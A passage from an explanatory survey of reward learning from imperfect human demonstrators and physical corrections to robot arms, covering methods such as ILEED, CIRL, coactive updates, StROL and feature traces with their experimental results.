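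The data don't always show whether the best policy differs from what the demonstrators did. If everyone chooses to go around in 80% of cases, the best policy may do the same, or it may always go around and everyone may have a skill of 0.6. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the learner can sometimes rule out such alternatives if it knows which abilities each situation requires and the situations share enough of them. Someone's behavior in one situation then narrows the range of skill they could have in another.

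One experiment tested whether ILEED could combine skills from different demonstrators. It placed three small tasks in a row: unlocking a door, crossing a gap in a strip of lava, and walking to a goal. Each of three simulated demonstrators was expert at one task and acted almost entirely at random in the other two. The best demonstrator earned 0.44 on average, a cloned policy 0.10, and ILEED 0.70. Without the demonstrators' identities, ILEED's score fell to 0.10, and without the descriptions of situations it fell to 0.19. When the demonstrators instead acted correctly half the time in the tasks they didn't know, estimating their skill no longer helped ILEED beat the best of them, who earned 0.90 to ILEED's 0.86.

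With real people, the gains were smaller. Six people of varying skill used a robot arm to demonstrate putting a square nut on a rod. Over seven mixes of their data, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong cloning method. With all six people's data, both succeeded 78% of the time. In chess endgames, ILEED ranked five groups of players in the same order as their ratings, but the policy it learned played badly. In these tests, ILEED modeled each person as having a single skill level, because letting skill vary by situation hadn't improved the results.

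ILEED treats every error as random, so it has no way to represent a person who reliably does the wrong thing. Beliaev and Pedarsani's successor, IRLEED, adds this possibility. It gives each person their own β for how consistently they act, and their own mistaken version of the reward:

reward that person i follows = shared reward + person i's deviation

People with a higher β have more influence on the shared reward. The equation has many solutions, including one where the shared reward is zero and the deviations account for everything. To prevent this, the method penalizes large deviations, so it tends to put what people have in common into the shared reward, including any mistake they all make.

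In a small gridworld with five simulated demonstrators, policies from IRLEED did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL. The researchers drew the demonstrators' deviations at random around zero, so the demonstrators shared no systematic error. In the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, IRLEED learned from demonstrators with both kinds of flaw, and its policy scored 1.34 times as much as the best of them. ILEED's policy, learned from the same recordings, scored only 0.84 times as much. Beliaev and Pedarsani checked the learned reward itself only in the gridworld, and they give no guarantee that it is closer to the true reward than a standard method's.

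### Using limits on how badly people do

A learner can also keep the feasible reward set, which is every reward function compatible with the observed behavior under stated assumptions, instead of choosing one best guess. Each new demonstrator may then rule out some of these rewards. This requires knowing a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible behavior.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where one demonstrator is optimal and the others are worse by at most a known amount. A racing team, for example, can observe a professional, test drivers and young talents. The professional's driving shows which actions are best. The others make mistakes, and the known limits on how much worse they are also limit how much those mistakes can hurt performance.

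In the simplest case, the optimal demonstrator takes one action and a worse demonstrator takes another, with rewards between 0 and 1. The optimal choice shows only that the first action's reward is at least as high as the second's. If we also know that the worse demonstrator's action earns at most 0.1 less, we can exclude 81% of the remaining pairs of rewards. Poiani and colleagues prove that a worse demonstrator provides this information only about actions that the optimal one never takes. The limit on the worse demonstrator's loss must also be tight enough to exclude some rewards. They also show that estimating the feasible set with these extra demonstrators is statistically harder than with the optimal one alone.

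Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal demonstrator. A reward stays in their feasible set only if it satisfies this constraint for every demonstrator k:

best possible total under the reward − demonstrator k's total under the reward ≤ εₖ

Here εₖ is the limit on demonstrator k's shortfall. Kim and colleagues fix the sum of all rewards, because otherwise making every reward tiny would satisfy any limit. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set, and it shrinks the set exactly when some reward function still in it would put the new demonstrator's shortfall above their limit.

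Their coverage theorem gives a condition under which flawed demonstrators are enough. A reward counts as wrong if the truly best behavior would fall short by more than a small amount δ under it. For every wrong reward, there must be a demonstrator who meets two requirements. The demonstrator's shortfall under some correct reward must be within δ of the limit, and switching from that correct reward to the wrong one must increase the best behavior's lead over the demonstrator. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward would then exceed the limit, so the learner can exclude that reward. Under all the rewards that remain, the best behavior falls short by at most δ. No single demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, and for any δ above zero, a finite number can be enough if suitable demonstrators exist.

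The feasible set can still contain useless rewards, such as one that is the same everywhere. To choose among the rest, Kim and colleagues compare the demonstrators with a baseline policy known to be poor. They pick the reward that maximizes the demonstrators' average lead over the baseline.

They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that an agent could use as shortcuts to its goal. In one version, each demonstrator knew a different portal and ignored the other 19. In the other, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the next knew two, and so on up to a demonstrator who knew all 20. The error is how far the truly best behavior falls short under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps:

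| What the demonstrators knew | Number of demonstrators | Kim and colleagues' method | Maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One different portal each | 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One different portal each | 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| One more portal each time | 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| One more portal each time | 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |

When each demonstrator knew one portal, the new method combined their knowledge almost completely, while maximum-entropy IRL barely improved. At any given portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators took the wrong action, and a method that fits the most frequent behavior follows the majority. However, a reward that is equal everywhere would score a perfect 0 on the error measure, so the low errors are meaningful only because the comparison with a poor baseline excludes such rewards. Kim and colleagues left a ranking method out of the comparison, saying that it did worse than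 both methods and needed an ordering that these demonstrators didn't have.

They also ran a small test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The task was answering arithmetic questions by calling up to five tools, such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others, and the baseline wrote "unknown" every time. After training, they measured how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool. This win rate averaged 0.702 for the new method and 0.323 for maximum-entropy IRL, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

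The new method scored 0.637 with one demonstrator and 0.752 with all five, so less than half of its lead over guessing came from combining demonstrators. The test measured only whether the model could recognize the better answer, not whether it could produce one.

The method depends on knowing the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. In both experiments, Kim and colleagues used a limit of 0.1 for every demonstrator, including those who knew one portal and those who knew all 20. The method worked without measuring each demonstrator's limit, but the experiments don't show how much error in the limits it can tolerate. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. This requires measuring performance, which is hard when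 people can't say what they want.

### Two people who each know half the task

To combine Ana's route with Ben's coaster, the three approaches need different kinds of help.

Ranking Ana's trip against Ben's doesn't help, because the two are equally good. If someone adds a trip that goes over the laptop and ends on bare wood, and ranks it below the others, T-REX can learn from both comparisons. Ana's trip differs from the new one only in going around the laptop, and Ben's only in ending on the coaster, so T-REX learns that each of these is better. If the two rewards add up, the robot will plan a trip that nobody showed it, around the laptop and onto the coaster. D-REX can't create this ranking by itself, because a clone of Ana and Ben already picks each option half the time, and adding noise doesn't change that.

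ILEED can't determine who is right, because the data at the laptop fit equally well whether Ana is the expert and Ben is guessing or the other way around. The same is true at the table, so four policies fit the data equally well and only one is correct. A third person who always went around the laptop would break the tie there correctly, but one who always went over it would break it wrongly.

For the method based on limits, suppose the robot is told that Ana and Ben each fall short by at most 1. The rewards for "around", "over", "coaster" and "wood" can't be negative and must add up to 2. The limits rule out a reward of 1 each for "around" and "wood", because Ben would fall short by 2, and a reward of 1 each for "over" and "coaster", because Ana would. But they allow a reward of 1 each for "over" and "wood", the exact opposite of the truth, because Ana and Ben would each fall short by only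 1. So it isn't enough that each half of the task has someone who does it well, and the condition in the coverage theorem isn't met here.

The poor baseline, which also made the ranking work, resolves this. If the robot knows that going over the laptop and using bare wood is bad, Kim and colleagues' rule selects the correct reward of 1 each for "around" and "coaster". The limits are still necessary, because without them a reward of 2 for "around" and nothing for "coaster" would fit the rule equally well. They must also be realistic. If a designer believed Ana was flawless and set her limit to 0, "coaster" could not be worth more than "wood", and the robot would have no reason to use the coaster.

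## What does a robot learn from a push on its arm?

Ana and Ben each had to show the robot a whole trip, including the parts they did badly. When a person corrects the robot instead, the robot moves the cup itself and the person changes only what looks wrong. An owner who sees the cup heading for the laptop can push the arm aside and let go. The robot's next move depends on whether it treats the push as a disturbance or as evidence of what the owner wants.

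Most arms that work near people treat it as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the standard method, the arm behaves as if springs and dampers connected it to its planned path:

robot's force = stiffness × (planned position − actual position) + damping × (planned speed − actual speed)

The arm gives way when someone pushes it, which is safer than resisting, and swings back when they let go. The owner therefore has to hold it aside all the way past the laptop, and again for the next cup. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017) argue that if someone has to push the arm off its planned path, the reward function behind the plan must be wrong. Their robot still gives way, but it also revises the reward function, so it finishes the trip differently after the owner lets go.

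### A decision problem with hidden weights

Losey and colleagues, who extended this work, write the reward at each moment as follows:

reward = θ · φ − λ × (size of the push)²

Here φ is a list of features, each scaled between 0 and 1, and θ is the list of their weights. Only the person knows θ. The constant λ sets the penalty for human effort, so the best outcome is for the robot to do what the person wants without being pushed.

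This makes the task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see part of the state. The robot can measure its joint angles and speeds, but it has to infer the weights from the pushes, which it assumes are noisily rational.

Solving such a problem exactly takes too long. Losey and colleagues cite a toy problem with four state dimensions that recent solvers couldn't solve exactly within a second. An arm with seven joints has fourteen state dimensions, plus one for each unknown weight, and it has to react while the person is still pushing. They therefore simplify in three ways. The robot plans as if it will know the weights at the next step, which separates learning from planning but means it never acts just to find out what the person wants. It keeps a single best estimate of the weights instead of a probability for every possible set.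 It also works with whole paths instead of computing the best action in every state.

The simplifications increased regret only a little in a small simulation, where a point moving on a plane had to carry a cup closer to a table. When the simulated person followed the assumed model, the fast version had a regret of 0.62 on a normalized scale, compared with 0.55 for a slower version that kept probabilities for two candidate weights. Both did much better than impedance control.

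*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) takes a more general approach, treating the person as a second player in a game instead of a source of clues. The human and the robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. This gives the human a reason to teach the robot, and doing the task as well as possible is often not the best way to teach.

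In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person can make two office items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Working alone, the person would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of both, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses the person 0.02 but adds 4.1 to the value of what the robot makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to demonstrate in this way, whatever the learning method assumes.

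Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a two-player game between a human and a robot, provably reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) for a single agent, but this POMDP is still hard to solve. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) makes solving it exponentially easier and drops the requirement that the human be rational. In the paper's solutions to larger problems, the human acts to teach the robot, and the robot interprets those actions as teaching.

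Losey and colleagues call this game the most general version of their problem, but their model of pushes does not account for people pushing to teach the robot. They assume that the robot will behave optimally after the push, which leaves nothing to teach. If the owner pushes the arm extra hard to teach the robot, it may conclude that the cup should stay extremely far from the laptop.

### From the push to a new path

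When someone pushes the arm, the robot first estimates which path the person had in mind. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed and moving neighboring points along smoothly. Without this smoothing, only the point that the person touched would move, leaving a spike in the path. The robot then adds up each feature along the bent path and along the original one, and changes its weights by the difference:

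new weights = old weights + α × (feature totals of the bent path − feature totals of the planned path)

Finally, it plans a new path with the new weights. If nobody pushes, the two paths are identical and the weights stay the same.

The rule follows from assuming that the bent path is better than the planned one. The robot chooses weights that make the bent path's reward exceed the planned path's by as much as possible, minus a penalty for moving away from its initial weights. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the solution is the initial weights plus α times the sum of the feature differences so far. With a larger step size α, the same corrections move the weights further from the initial estimate.

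The plus sign in the update is correct only if θ contains reward weights, so that a higher θ · Φ is better. Bajcsy and colleagues derive the rule this way, but in their experiment they score paths with θ · Φ as a cost to be minimized, which requires a minus sign. If an engineer combined the plus sign with a planner that minimizes cost, the robot would move closer to the laptop each time someone pushed it away.

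Suppose the owner's push increases the cup's distance from the laptop by 0.4, lowers its height by 0.1 and increases its tilt by 0.2. With a step size of 0.5, the weights change like this:

| Feature | Change in feature total | Weight change if all features count | Weight change if only the largest counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from laptop | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Height | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
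| Cup tilt | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0 |

The owner tilted the coffee cup by accident, because it is hard to move a seven-jointed arm sideways without also turning its hand. If the robot had a weight of −0.05 on tilt before the push, the update in the middle column raises it to +0.05, and the robot now prefers to tilt the cup.

Replanning makes learning more useful than just following the push. In a simulated laptop task, Losey and colleagues compared their learning robot with one that bent its path after each push and kept the bent path. After four pushes, the learning robot avoided the laptop without further help. The other robot changed only the part of its path near each push, so the simulated person had to push more often and with more total effort.

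The rule predates this work on pushes. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012) for systems such as search engines, where users improve a result slightly without finding the best one. They used searches by 16 students to test whether users' behavior points to improvements. Moving the results a student clicked to the top made the ranking better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%.

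They also prove a limit on the average regret after T rounds:

average regret ≤ (average slack ÷ q) + 2R‖w‖ ÷ (q × √T)

Here q is the fraction of the possible improvement that a good correction achieves, and the slack is how far the actual corrections fall short of that. R is an upper limit on the size of the features, and ‖w‖ is the size of the true weights. The second term halves when the number of rounds quadruples, even if each correction is only a small improvement. But the first term stays the same if people keep making the same mistake. If an owner's sore shoulder made every push go the wrong way, there would be no useful guarantee, however long the robot kept learning.

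*Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to robot arms doing household and grocery checkout tasks. Users could move one point on a proposed path or pick a better path from a ranked list, and the robot then proposed a new path. Bajcsy and colleagues apply nearly the same update during the movement, so the correction already helps with the current cup.

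### Which changes did the person intend?

To deal with accidental changes like the tilt, Losey and colleagues assume that a person means to change only one feature with each push. They scale the features so that changes in them are comparable, and the robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. The last column of the table shows this for the example. The owner can still teach the robot about other features with later pushes.

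In the simulations, a person wanted the cup closer to the table and didn't care how close it came to their body. When the person's pushes were perfect, updating one weight gave the same result as updating all of them. When the pushes were noisy and tended to pull the arm toward the person, the robot that updated all the weights learned to come closer to the person, who then had to undo this. The person spent an average of 5.24 time steps correcting that robot, compared with 3.56 for the robot that updated one weight.

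The one-feature rule also discards information. If the owner wants the cup both lower and farther from the laptop, one good push could teach both, but the robot will learn only one. The robot can also pick the wrong feature. Suppose the owner meant to lower the cup by 0.1 and the arm slipped 0.4 sideways. Under the one-feature rule, the robot learns only from the slip, while updating the weights of all the features would at least have moved the height weight in the right direction.

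### Two studies with a real arm

Ten people with technical backgrounds took part in the first study. In each of three tasks, a seven-joint arm carried a cup along a 15-second path and did one thing wrong: it tilted the cup, carried it too high above the table, or passed over a laptop. The participants attempted each task twice with a learning robot and twice with one that used only impedance control. The researchers showed them the desired path beforehand and told them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible.

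With the learning robot, people used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and the resulting paths were closer to the desired ones. They also rated the two robots on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better:

| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needed little effort | 1.25 | 5.10 |
| Worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
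| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The difference in the last row was not significant. One participant said that after a hard enough push, the robot seemed to "fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. People could see that the robot's behavior had changed, but not what it had learned.

This study showed that learning from pushes is better than ignoring them. That baseline is easy to beat, because a robot under impedance control that ignores pushes returns to the wrong path every time. The learning problem was also easy, because each task had only one unknown weight. The robot could hardly learn the wrong thing from a push, and updating one weight was the same as updating all of them.

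The second study, with twelve people, compared the two rules. In one task, the robot had the wrong weight only for height above the table. In the other, it also had the wrong weight for the angle of the cup. The results were better for the one-feature rule when there was more to correct:

| Measure | Only height wrong | Height and cup angle wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better |
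| Cup angle on the final learned path | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Height on the final learned path | Updating everything better | One-feature rule better |
| Weight changes in the wrong direction | Fewer with one-feature rule | Fewer with one-feature rule |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

In the task with one wrong weight, changing one weight at a time protected the cup angle, which was right from the start, but the robot ended up with a worse height than when it updated every weight. This is surprising, since the rule seems made for such a task. A possible reason is that the robot learned nothing about height from any push that turned the cup more than it lowered it. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule works better only when the teaching task is complicated enough, and leave open which rule is better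 for simple tasks.

Participants thought that the one-feature robot updated its understanding more correctly and needed less undoing. They didn't feel significantly more successful with it, and they didn't find its learning mistakes easier to fix. The researchers had told participants which rule the robot was using, so they could adapt their pushes to it, and the ratings may partly reflect their expectations. In both studies, the robot had the right two or three features, all easy to understand, so neither study tested a robot that lacked a feature for what the person was correcting.

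### Keeping track of uncertainty

When the owner pushes the robot's arm to move the cup away from the laptop, the push may also move the cup away from a nearby table. The robot then learns to avoid both, although the owner may be happy for the cup to pass over the table. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, argue that the robot should be confident about the laptop and unsure about the table, and a single best estimate of the owner's preferences can't represent that difference.

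They replace the fixed step size with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. It stores a variance for each weight, which measures how uncertain the weight is, and also tracks how errors in different weights go together. In the simplest case, with one weight whose increase by 1 raises the feature total of the best path by 1, the step size becomes:

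step size = variance of the weight ÷ (variance of the weight + variance of the noise in the person's corrections)

Suppose the noise has a variance of 1. A weight with a variance of 1 gets a step size of 0.5, so a feature change of 0.4 moves it by 0.2, as in the earlier example. Its variance then falls to 0.5, and the next step size is 0.33. A well-estimated weight, with a variance of 0.01, gets a step size of about 0.01, and the same change moves it by only 0.004. An accidental tilt would therefore barely change the tilt weight if that weight was already well estimated. The filter can also allow for preferences that drift over time, which keeps the step sizes from shrinking so far that the robot stops learning.

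The robot can use the variances to choose what to practice, much as Villin and colleagues' learner chose its mazes. Before anyone corrects it, the robot can calculate how much a correction would reduce its uncertainty and use the result to pick a starting position or a virtual scene. For example, a robot that is unsure about the table will start closer to it.

Once nobody is there to correct it, the robot should instead avoid whatever it is unsure about. Losey and O'Malley have it consider its best estimate along with versions in which the weights are one standard deviation higher or lower, which gives five candidates for two weights. The robot then plans for the candidate whose best path earns the least. In their simulation, this made the robot avoid crossing the table when it didn't know whether the owner minded.

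The tests used 48 simulated scenes with different positions for the arm, laptop and table. The filter assumes that people aim for the best path but make random errors. The simulated person departed from this assumption systematically, moving only the worst point of the robot's path toward where it should be. The filter still learned faster than the standard rule. Choosing the scenes helped most when the robot already had a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other. No real people took part, and the simulated corrections, though incomplete, always pointed toward the right path.

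### Corrections that make sense only together

All of these methods treat each push as separate evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this fails. Two robot arms carry a full grocery bag between them toward the wrong side of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Moving the first arm toward the correct side squeezes or stretches the bag, and moving the second restores its shape. A robot that interprets the first push separately from the second concludes that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

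Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of pushes under each candidate reward function. The score adds up the rewards of the paths after every push, counting recent ones more, and subtracts the effort:

score = sum of the discounted rewards of the corrected paths − γ × sum of (size of each push)²

The robot then compares this score with the highest score the person could have achieved under that reward function with the same number of pushes. If the person doesn't care about the bag's shape, the second push was largely wasted, and a better sequence was available. If the person does care, squeezing the bag a little and then restoring it may be the best anyone can do with one arm at a time. The comparison therefore favors the explanation that the person cares about the shape. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the robot does it in advance for each candidate reward function.

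Nine people corrected two real robot arms, five times each. The robot had to infer which of three reward functions the researchers had assigned. It was right 82% of the time with the new method, 53% when it used only the final path, and 31% when it treated the pushes as independent. Guessing would have been right 33% of the time, so in this task the robot learned nothing from the pushes when it treated them as independent.

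In a browser task, 15 people used arrow keys to correct one or two simulated robots. With one robot, looking only at the final path worked about as well as considering the whole sequence of corrections, because people could fix nearly everything by the end. With two robots that had to keep their distance from each other, the final path was much less informative. A robot that waits for the final path can't improve during the task, whereas the new method can, but only because it chooses from a short list of reward functions prepared beforehand.

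### People who push too hard

Even a push in the right direction can make the estimate worse. Suppose the true weight on distance from the laptop is 0.1, the robot's estimate is 0, and the step size is 0.5. A gentle push that changes the feature by 0.2 raises the estimate to 0.1, the true weight. A hard push that changes it by 0.6 raises the estimate to 0.3, which is further from the true weight than 0 was. The robot then stays too far from the laptop. The owner may push it back too hard as well, and if this continues, the estimate may never settle.

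Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, treat this as a stability problem, like keeping a steering system from oscillating. They work out when an update brings the estimate closer to the truth:

(length of the step)² < 2 × (step · error)

The error is the true weights minus the estimate. With a single weight, the condition is that the step must go toward the true weight and be less than twice as long as the error. The hard push fails this condition because its step of 0.3 is more than twice the error of 0.1.

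A robot can't check this condition in use because the true weights are unknown. Mehta and colleagues therefore train a neural network in simulation, where the true weights are known. The network adds a correction to the ordinary update and is trained to make as many simulated pushes as possible satisfy the condition. The simulated people push imperfectly, and the designer chooses a prior over what they want. If the prior includes only people who want the robot to avoid the laptop and people who don't care about it, a wide range of imperfect pushes will teach the robot one of these two preferences rather than something in between.

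In simulations with a robot arm, this method had lower regret than the ordinary rule and the one-feature rule, even when people were noisier and more biased than in training. In a driving simulation, where the robot had to predict whether a human driver would change lanes, its advantage mostly disappeared when people were noisier and more biased than in training. When what people wanted didn't match the prior, the method did about as well as the existing ones.

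Twelve people then taught a real seven-joint arm to carry a cup past a plate and a pitcher of water. Mehta and colleagues compared their method with the one-feature rule and with a method from Bobu and colleagues that ignores pushes unrelated to any known feature. With the new method, people spent significantly less time correcting the robot and found it more intuitive to teach, and the robot ended up with lower regret. With the two older methods, some people kept correcting for a long time without success. Others gave up after a few pushes, and a robot that learns only from pushes can't distinguish someone who has given up from someone who is satisfied.

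In two of the three tasks, the prior already included what people had to teach, so part of the gain came from telling the robot in advance what people were likely to want. The third task required something outside the prior, but the significance tests combine all three. Mehta and colleagues limit the network's correction to at most the size of the ordinary update. Without such a limit, the network could shift what the robot learns from every push toward the expected answers, and an owner with an unusual preference couldn't teach it to the robot.

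## What if the robot has no concept of the thing being corrected?

The updates in the previous section divide a push among features the robot already has. Suppose its designer thought to include height and path length but not distance from the laptop. The owner pushes the arm sideways. This moves the cup 0.4 further from the laptop, but the robot only measures that the new path is 0.1 lower and 0.2 longer. With a step size of 0.5, it lowers its weight on height by 0.05 and raises its weight on path length by 0.1. It now favors low, roundabout paths, and if someone moves the laptop, such a path may pass over the keyboard.

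A robot that tracks its uncertainty by storing a probability for every combination of weights still has this problem. It only works out which combination is most likely, and here they are all wrong. Bobu and colleagues argue that the robot should also estimate whether any of the combinations can explain what the person did.

### Noticing that nothing fits

Their method estimates β together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance, as designers usually do. A high β fits best when some known reward makes the person's behavior look nearly optimal, and a low β fits best when the behavior looks random under every known reward. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the method fixes the overall size of the weights to make values of β comparable.

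Suppose the owner can choose a short route over the laptop, a medium route around it, or a long route around the whole table. The robot knows only about path length. It considers one reward that favors short paths (1, 0 and −1 for the three routes) and one that favors long paths (−1, 0 and 1). The owner takes the medium route, which has the same probability under both:

P(medium) = 1 ÷ (exp(β) + 1 + exp(−β))

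This is 0.33 when β is 0, 0.12 when β is 2, and 0.007 when β is 5. After three medium trips, the data favor a β of 0 over a β of 2 by 23 to 1. When β is 0, all rewards predict the same behavior, so the robot does not change its beliefs about the weights.

Bobu and colleagues tested this check on demonstrations from twelve people. When the researchers asked participants to keep the cup away from the laptop, a feature the robot had, it inferred the right weights with high confidence from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When participants were asked to keep the cup away from their own body, a feature the robot lacked, its confidence was low for every hypothesis. But when the researchers changed the starting position, some paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. The check can't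 catch this kind of error, because a known feature explains the behavior well. The remaining demonstrations passed close to the laptop, and including them lowered the robot's confidence again.

The method can also fail when the robot does have the right concept. The robot measured closeness to the table by adding up the distance along the whole path, so the best possible demonstration moves the cup straight down to the tabletop and then slides it along. People lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked too noisy to interpret, but all twelve together pointed to the right feature.

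For pushes, the full calculation is too slow to run while someone is holding the arm. The robot instead compares the push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

estimate of β = k ÷ [2λ × (size of the push² − size of the smallest sufficient push²)]

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose a downward push of size 1 would have lowered the cup as much as the owner's push did. If the owner pushed with size 1.1, nearly straight down, the difference of squares is 0.21. If the owner pushed with size 3, mostly sideways, the difference is 8, and the estimate of β is 38 times lower. The wasted effort suggests that the owner wasn't trying to lower the cup. The robot then multiplies its usual update by the probability that a known feature explains the push. It needs examples to turn β into that probability,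 so the researchers told twelve more people what to aim for and collected single pushes from them.

In a final study, another twelve people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, the new method led to significantly lower regret than the standard update, and people reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. But people didn't feel the robot understood them any better. The method stops the robot from learning something false, but it doesn't supply the missing feature, so the owner still has to push the cup away from the laptop on every trip.

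Bobu and colleagues also note that a low β has two possible causes, a missing feature or a wrong behavioral model. A clumsy push for a reason the robot can represent can look just like a skillful push for a reason it can't. The owner with the sore shoulder wouldn't produce a low β, because always taking the short path fits the path length feature perfectly. A robot with many features will nearly always find one that fits a single push, so it needs more varied evidence to detect a missing feature.

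### Teaching a feature by hand

Once the robot has noticed a gap, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, have it ask the owner for what they call feature traces. These are more specific than full demonstrations, which the robot could instead use to train a neural network to predict reward directly from the positions of the arm and the objects. To give a feature trace, the owner holds the cup above the laptop, where the missing feature is strongest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The owner then repeats this in other directions and from other heights, and never has to put the feature into words.

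A small neural network learns a function that gives each position a value between 0 and 1. For any two moments on a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. Training raises the probability of this order under the noisy rationality formula, with the feature in place of a reward, so it tolerates wobbles in the person's hand. Training also treats the starting points of all traces as equal, and the end points as equal, which puts the traces on a common scale. A trace with 39 recorded moments, the average in one experiment, supplies 741 ordered pairs.

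Once the robot has learned the new feature from the traces, it adds the feature with a weight of 0 and uses the push it couldn't explain to learn how much the feature matters. That push reduced closeness to the laptop by 0.4, more than it changed any other feature. Under the one-feature rule with a step size of 0.5, the weight on closeness becomes −0.2, and the weights on height and path length don't change.

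The researchers compared this method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. Someone familiar with the algorithm taught a real arm in three tasks, each with one missing feature, and the researchers checked the learned rewards at 10,000 positions within the arm's reach. Rewards learned from traces were more accurate with every amount of data tested, and they improved with more traces. Rewards learned from demonstrations showed no such trend with up to ten demonstrations. One likely reason is that traces start where the reward is lowest, and good demonstrations never go there.

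Twelve people new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, with ten traces for each. Their features were much closer in quality to an expert's than to those of an untrained network. Rewards built on these novices' features were more accurate than rewards learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm, although an expert supplied the corrections that set the weights.

But the researchers told these people which feature to teach. Bobu and colleagues say they still need to test whether people can teach features they know only implicitly, as users would have to when correcting a robot at home, and that some features, such as comfort, may be too abstract to trace by hand. The network also had trouble learning from positions and orientations together, so the researchers gave it only whichever mattered for each feature. A robot that has just detected a missing feature wouldn't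 have the information to make that choice.

A later version, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also covers learning from demonstrations. The person teaches each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task. This requires more of people than the version that starts from a push, because a push shows that something is wrong and roughly when. To teach every feature first, people must know what they care about before the robot has done anything wrong.

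### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Suppose a cup stands next to the laptop, and the owner doesn't mind if the arm passes over the cup. Every trace that leads away from the laptop also leads away from the cup, so the robot can't tell from traces which object matters. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), the person can correct the scene instead. The system replays the same robot motion while the person moves objects until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion stays the same, its height, speed and path length can't explain the edit, so the explanation must be the objects that moved.

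When the researchers tested this case, none of their models learned from arm movements that the laptop was the problem, and all of them heavily penalized the area around both objects. From edits that moved the laptop away, one model learned a feature close to the true one. This model receives the gripper's position relative to each object, and the object's type and properties. Moving the laptop left therefore changes the input in the same way as moving the gripper right, so the model can learn from both kinds of correction. Two other models, which work out relations between objects for themselves, learned to avoid too wide an area. The network from feature-expansive reward learning couldn't link the feature to the laptop at all.

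Edits can also express preferences that no arm movement can, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop beside it. The models that work out relations did better when a preference depended on an object's properties. In a test with arm movements, the laptop mattered only when the robot carried an open cup. After seeing examples with both open and closed cups, these models made almost no errors for the closed cup.

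Ngui and colleagues generated all the corrections themselves, and they plan a user study to find out how people choose between moving the robot and moving the scene. That choice matters a great deal for the method, because someone who wants more room between a heavy vase and a laptop will probably move the laptop, which is lighter. The laptop is involved in the correction, but the robot would be wrong to conclude that it is the thing to protect. The researchers also entered by hand which objects were open, fragile or hot, so the robot would again have no feature for a preference that depends on some other property.

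### When the feature exists but nobody has shown it

A robot may have a feature for the laptop and still learn nothing about it, because the demonstrator neglected that feature. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, by Merker and colleagues, has the robot name such features and ask for more demonstrations. Their user study helps separate two possible reasons this works. People might give better demonstrations, or the robot might interpret them better because it knows what people were attending to.

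Twelve people guided a real arm under three conditions. The robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed how it would currently do the task, or named the feature it was unsure about. The new demonstrations changed the reward of the robot's preferred motions, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 |
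| Showed its current behavior | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Named the feature, but learned from all demonstrations in the same way | −0.017 |

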